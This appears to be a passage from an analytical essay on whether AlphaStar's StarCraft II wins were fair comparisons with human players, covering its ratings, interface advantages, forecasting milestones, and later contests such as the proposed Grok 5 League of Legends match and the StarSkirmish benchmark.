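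The January agent's rating of 7,000 came from games between programs and may not carry over to games against people. When the finished version of AlphaStar played people on the ladder that summer, Vinyals and colleagues measured its rating with Protoss, its best race, at 6,275 after 44 days of training. In Blizzard's model, the chance of winning is roughly Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a player truly at 7,000 would beat one at 6,275 about nine times in ten. The later agent had a tighter action cap and played on more maps and with more races, which may explain the gap. The lower rating is still a reason to doubt that the January agent would have scored 7,000 against people.

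DeepMind also can't easily cite the camera agent's rating as evidence of its strength while blaming its loss to MaNa on having only seven days of training. If the agent was nearly as strong as its rating suggests, too little training is a weak explanation for the loss. If the short training had left it much weaker than the December agents, its leaderboard rating didn't reflect that.

In a later experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that using a camera did weaken agents. Among agents trained only by imitating people, those without a camera beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 96% of games, compared with 87% for those with one. Both the agents and their opponent were far below professional level, so the result doesn't show how much difference the camera would make in a match against MaNa.

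But the inference would fail even if the camera did not weaken the agent at all. Every agent on the leaderboard gave commands at a program's speed and selected units without a mouse. When both sides of every game share an advantage, the ratings don't measure how much it helps against an opponent who lacks it. At best, the camera agent's rating showed that AlphaStar did not need to see the whole map, but not whether it needed its speed.

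A series of games between people and a camera agent with slower, less precise control would have tested the claim. DeepMind had only one game, against MaNa, in which it changed the agent's view but not its control, and the agent lost. That loss is also weak evidence, because an agent that beats MaNa 80% of the time would still lose one game in five.

### What remained in the ladder version

On the ladder, AlphaStar had to move a camera, and DeepMind counted each camera move towards the cap of 22 actions in five seconds. Cloaked enemies appeared in its list of units only when they were within the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues list the differences from human play that were left, and some of them made the game harder for AlphaStar:

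| | AlphaStar on the ladder | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Visible enemy units off screen | Knows the owner and exact position of each, but not what kind of unit it is | Sees marks on a small overview map |
| Selecting units | Any set of units, anywhere on the map | Units on screen, or a control group set up earlier |
| Aiming on screen | Less accurate, because one grid of 256 by 256 points covers the whole map | More accurate |
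| Aiming off screen | More accurate, on the same grid | Less accurate |
| Enemy armour upgrades and time until a unit can fire again | Listed | Has to infer or remember them |
| Units hidden behind other units | Listed | Has to infer or remember them |
| Surprises | Cannot respond until a wait it has already chosen is over | Can respond at any time |

A single action by the agent could also contain a selection, an ability and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions when a person does the same. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* makes the related objection that, even with the camera, AlphaStar could click on objects that human experts could not see on their screens.

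Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra freedom to select and aim, because its training kept pulling it back towards human habits. They cite a statement by their co-author TLO, but he did not mention selecting or aiming off screen. He found the camera convincing because AlphaStar no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places, and he thought AlphaStar was better than people in some respects and worse in others. Diego Schwimer, a professional who also advised the team, told DeepMind that AlphaStar had "the reflexes and speed of the best pros".

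The replays give some reason to think AlphaStar used some of this freedom. Players recognised its accounts partly because it never used control groups, and Korzekwa had not known anyone to play at a high level without them. People need control groups because finding and clicking units takes time. AlphaStar could specify any set of units directly, so it probably relied on that ability throughout, even if it seldom used it on units that were off screen.

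## What counts as beating humans in a forecast

Even on the ladder, AlphaStar could select units in ways no mouse allows, so a determined critic could still deny that it had played on human terms. This causes trouble for people who forecast AI progress. They ask experts when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a stated achievement together with the conditions that decide whether a program has reached it. "AI beats humans at StarCraft" comes with no conditions, and it could refer to at least three achievements:

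| Milestone | Conditions | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Beating professionals | Any interface, any speed | December 2018 |
| Reaching the top league | Camera view, capped action rate | 2019 |
| Beating the best players from the screen | Screen images only, human speed | Not by AlphaStar; unclear whether any later program has done it |

### Beating professionals

AlphaStar reached this milestone on 12 December 2018 if TLO counts as a professional while playing Protoss, which is not his usual race. Otherwise, it reached the milestone on 19 December, when it beat MaNa. The conditions are so loose that the dispute over AlphaStar's speed and camera doesn't affect whether it reached the milestone, only how much the milestone means.

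An AI Impacts page by Korzekwa (2020) uses a stronger label for the same wins, "superhuman". It estimates that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to superhuman, counting from the original game's release in 1998 to the win over MaNa. Korzekwa's impression, from talking to people who write StarCraft programs, is that a programmer in 1998 could already have written one that beat a beginner without seeing hidden information.

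The label goes further than Korzekwa's own text. He writes that the win implies only that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, not that it was generally stronger than MaNa, and that it would compare less well if it could not give commands faster than a person. On that reading, programs had reached the upper part of the human range by 2018 but had not clearly passed it, so crossing the range takes at least 21 years. Using that figure to predict how fast AI will cross the human range at other tasks would give too short a time.

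### Reaching the top league

For the ladder test, Vinyals and colleagues entered three versions of AlphaStar for each race: one trained only to imitate people, one with 27 days of further training, and one with 44. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the maps and picked opponents from the players who had opted in, as most had. The players did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and AlphaStar was not given its opponents' identities.

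The version of AlphaStar that had only imitated people averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. These ratings put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so up to about 180 people there still had higher ratings.

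A high league position does not tell us whether AlphaStar would beat a given professional, but the ratings allow an estimate. The team checked its rating method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, while the ladder itself reported an average of 6,336. The ladder's formula, Φ(d/568), turns a difference in rating, d, into a chance of winning a game. With Protoss, d is 6,275 − 6,336 = −61, so the chance is Φ(−0.107), or 46%. The last column assumes that the games of a match are independent:

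| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Difference from TLO | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a best-of-five match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | −61 | 46% | 42% |
| Terran | 6,048 | −288 | 31% | 17% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | −501 | 19% | 5% |

In December 2018, an earlier AlphaStar beat TLO 5-0. A player with a 46% chance of winning each game would win five in a row about once in 50 attempts. TLO was playing an unfamiliar race in December, which explains part of the difference, but the later AlphaStar also no longer had a full view of the map and was allowed less than half the burst speed.

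Korzekwa had guessed as much in September 2019, before DeepMind published any ratings. He worked from replays, videos, players' claims on Reddit and his own memory of the suspected accounts' records. Those accounts had won about 90–95% of their early matches, and he estimated they were winning most of their games against Grandmasters. He still thought their ratings were too low for AlphaStar to be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

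The published ratings support him clearly for Terran and Zerg, but only weakly for Protoss. By the same formula, a rating based on 30 games against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 130 points. Within one standard error, Protoss AlphaStar's chance of beating TLO ranges from 37% to 55%. Its rating also averages over opponents of all three races, and it won every game it played against Terran, so 6,275 may overstate its strength against a Zerg specialist such as TLO.

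The formula also assumes that AlphaStar's opponents learn nothing about it from one game to the next. Vinyals and colleagues say that their test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. This matters because MaNa had found a weakness by his sixth game. *Leveling the Playing Field*, by Rodrigo Canaan and three co-authors, describes a clearer example from OpenAI's Dota 2 program. When OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days in April 2019, it won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times in a row. DeepMind did not test whether AlphaStar could win a long series against a prepared professional, which would be a harder milestone than reaching Grandmaster.

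### Beating the best players from the screen

AI Impacts asked experts about StarCraft II in 2016, two years before the matches. According to Korzekwa, the question described a program that receives only a video of the screen and beats the top human players at least half the time. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a program existing by 2021.

Korzekwa asked a similar question in his informal survey of early 2019. He asked how long it would take to see a program that received only screen pixels, had human-level APM and reaction speed, and was "very clearly better than the best humans". The median answer from the 20 respondents was two years, and the mean, weighted by expertise, was a little under four years. On average, respondents rated their own expertise at just under five out of ten in both StarCraft II and AI.

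Both medians point to 2021, but for different achievements. The 2016 condition, as Korzekwa gives it, restricts what the program sees but not how fast it acts. A program that read the screen and fought at 3,000 APM could meet it but fail Korzekwa's version, which also requires clear superiority rather than an even score. His respondents were therefore forecasting a harder task for about the same date. He warns that he did not word the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers.

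AlphaStar met neither condition, because every version that played people read a list of units. In September 2019 Korzekwa still thought the 2016 forecasts were reasonable, because people who knew more about machine learning had given him the impression that adding screen input was achievable. It is unclear whether any program has done it since.

Even this milestone would not put programs and people on equal terms. *Leveling the Playing Field* points out that a program working from pixels can judge far more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range. Human eyes also have a blind spot and see poorly at the edges. People have an advantage too, because they recognise a coin or a fire on sight and can guess what it does in a game, an ability that was difficult to build into a program in 2019.

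### Broad trends or fixed conditions

Korzekwa found it hard to compare AlphaStar with human players even with a full record of every game, and he expects comparisons to be harder still for tasks such as driving and novel writing. He tentatively suggests that we worry less about direct comparisons between people and AI and "keep watching the broad strokes of what's going on".

He thought we could already draw one such broad lesson from AlphaStar. Either AI can plan over long periods, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities can be done with little of them. That conclusion holds whether or not the matches were fair.

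The *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues, which came out six weeks after Korzekwa's post, has some evidence on this question. AlphaStar chose its actions directly from what it had observed, without simulating how the game might continue the way a chess program does. It also depended heavily on human strategy. In the simplified setup that DeepMind used to test the action caps, agents that made full use of human games reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Agents trained without any human games reached only 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" opponent.

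This suggests that AlphaStar took many of its plans from people and that training then selected and refined them. If so, playing StarCraft II well takes less planning than it seems, at least for a player who can copy openings others have worked out. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a network may learn to anticipate events without running an explicit simulation.

Watching broad trends is less useful to someone who has to say whether a forecast came true. Two people can agree on everything AlphaStar did and still disagree about whether AI had beaten humans at StarCraft by the end of 2018. The 2016 survey avoided this problem by specifying that the AI had to play from a video of the screen. Korzekwa could therefore show in one sentence that AlphaStar's wins had not settled that forecast, without having to sort any clicks.

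To fix conditions in advance, a forecaster has to know which differences could matter. *Leveling the Playing Field* offers a list of seven, which its authors call dimensions of fairness. Applied to AlphaStar, mostly in its ladder version, they look like this:

| Dimension | AlphaStar | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A list of units, with full detail only inside the camera's view | A screen |
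| Output | Direct commands, with a cap on their rate | Mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | Up to 200 years of play for a December agent | Years of practice |
| Knowledge | 971,000 human games to imitate | Other people's games and advice |
| Computing power | One consumer graphics card during a game; for training, 12 agents with 32 of Google's AI chips each, over 44 days | A brain |
| Psychology | No fatigue or nerves | Both |
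| Common sense | Only what it learned from the game | General knowledge of the world |

Contests between people usually have rules only for input and output, such as weight classes or drug bans. Other differences count as part of a player's skill, so knowing more chess openings isn't considered unfair. The three StarCraft milestones follow the same custom. They differ in what the program may see and how fast it may act, but none accounts for its 200 years of practice. A forecaster interested in how quickly AI learns would need a fourth milestone that limits training.

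Canaan and his co-authors use the list to argue that no comparison can be completely fair unless the program is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They did not compile it for forecasters, but their argument implies that someone has to choose which differences to allow. It is better to choose before the result is known, when nobody can pick the conditions that favour their side. The paper gives the example of Peter Stone and colleagues, who set out restrictions for a future soccer match between robots and people, including that the robots should not run much faster than a human and should communicate only through sounds people could hear.

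When a forecast fixes its conditions, the milestone may stay unmet only because nobody tries to meet it. DeepMind had dropped the camera from its early agents mainly to save computation, and working from screen images would have made the problem even harder. *Leveling the Playing Field* warns that insisting on screen images could hold up research on games until computer vision is largely solved. If every laboratory avoids screen images for these reasons, the outcome of a forecast that requires them will depend as much on laboratories' interest as on their ability.

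A forecaster can reduce this problem by asking about several versions of a milestone. OpenAI's work on Dota 2 shows how far apart the dates can be. Its program beat a leading player one against one in 2017 and a team of five semi-professionals in 2018, then lost to professionals later that year. It beat the world champions in April 2019, still with a limited choice of characters. If a survey had asked only when AI would "beat humans at Dota 2", its organisers would have had to choose among these dates afterwards.

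### Two later contests

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match with many of the conditions that AlphaStar's critics had wanted. He wrote on X that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, should try in 2026 to beat the best human team at League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two constraints, which were that Grok would look at the monitor through a camera and see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and that it would react and click no faster than a human.

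According to Sheep Esports (2025), world champions T1 accepted the challenge, and a co-founder of the game's publisher replied that they should discuss it. The date and the players had not been decided. Outlook Respawn's *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* reports that Faker, T1's best-known player, told a press conference on 18 December that he believed his team could win.

No public reports of the match had appeared by early December 2026. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had just released Grok 4.6. The vendor CometAPI wrote that Grok 5 was in training and that Musk planned to release it before the end of the year.

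Musk's conditions deal with input better than DeepMind's did, but they leave much of the old dispute unresolved. Korzekwa found that StarCraft professionals are much faster at managing their base than at fighting. A program allowed the higher rate throughout would satisfy the wording of "no faster than human" and still fight faster than any of its opponents.

The constraints also don't specify how accurately Grok may click, how many games the teams would play, whether T1 could study Grok's play beforehand, or how five copies of Grok would communicate. *Leveling the Playing Field* cites a complaint that OpenAI's Dota 2 program played like a team with telepathy, and people could make the same complaint if Grok won.

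What a win would show also depends on how much Grok had trained on the game. Musk said Grok 5 was designed to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting", according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. But Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge* reports that by late 2025 xAI had a dedicated team working to get Grok to Challenger, the top rank in League of Legends. If Grok beat T1 after special training on the game, the win would still count under Musk's two constraints, but it would be much weaker evidence that Grok can pick up any game from its instructions.

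The other contest has precise conditions but no human players. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), language models had one hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an expansion of the original 1998 game. They could play practice games but not search the internet. Each model made five attempts, and each resulting program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive programs written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs.

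The test compares an hour of programming by a model with programs that people could spend as long as they liked writing, and McPheeters says the time limit is a factor. Reporting the result as humans still beating AI at StarCraft would therefore be misleading. A perfect score would not show that AI beats human players either, because human-written programs of this kind had not beaten even strong casual players as of 2019, according to Vinyals and colleagues.

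A forecaster could copy StarSkirmish's fixed set of opponents, which keeps the standard the same from year to year. McPheeters introduced it to replace the previous version's ratings, which were based partly on the models' games against one another and so depended on which models took part. The standard for entering the Grandmaster league, by contrast, changes depending on who is playing.

The results are also some evidence against relying on broad trends alone. Only nine models were tested, but their StarSkirmish scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used general measure of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra came first at writing StarCraft programs but only tied for fourth on the index, so a forecaster who followed only the index would have picked the wrong winner.
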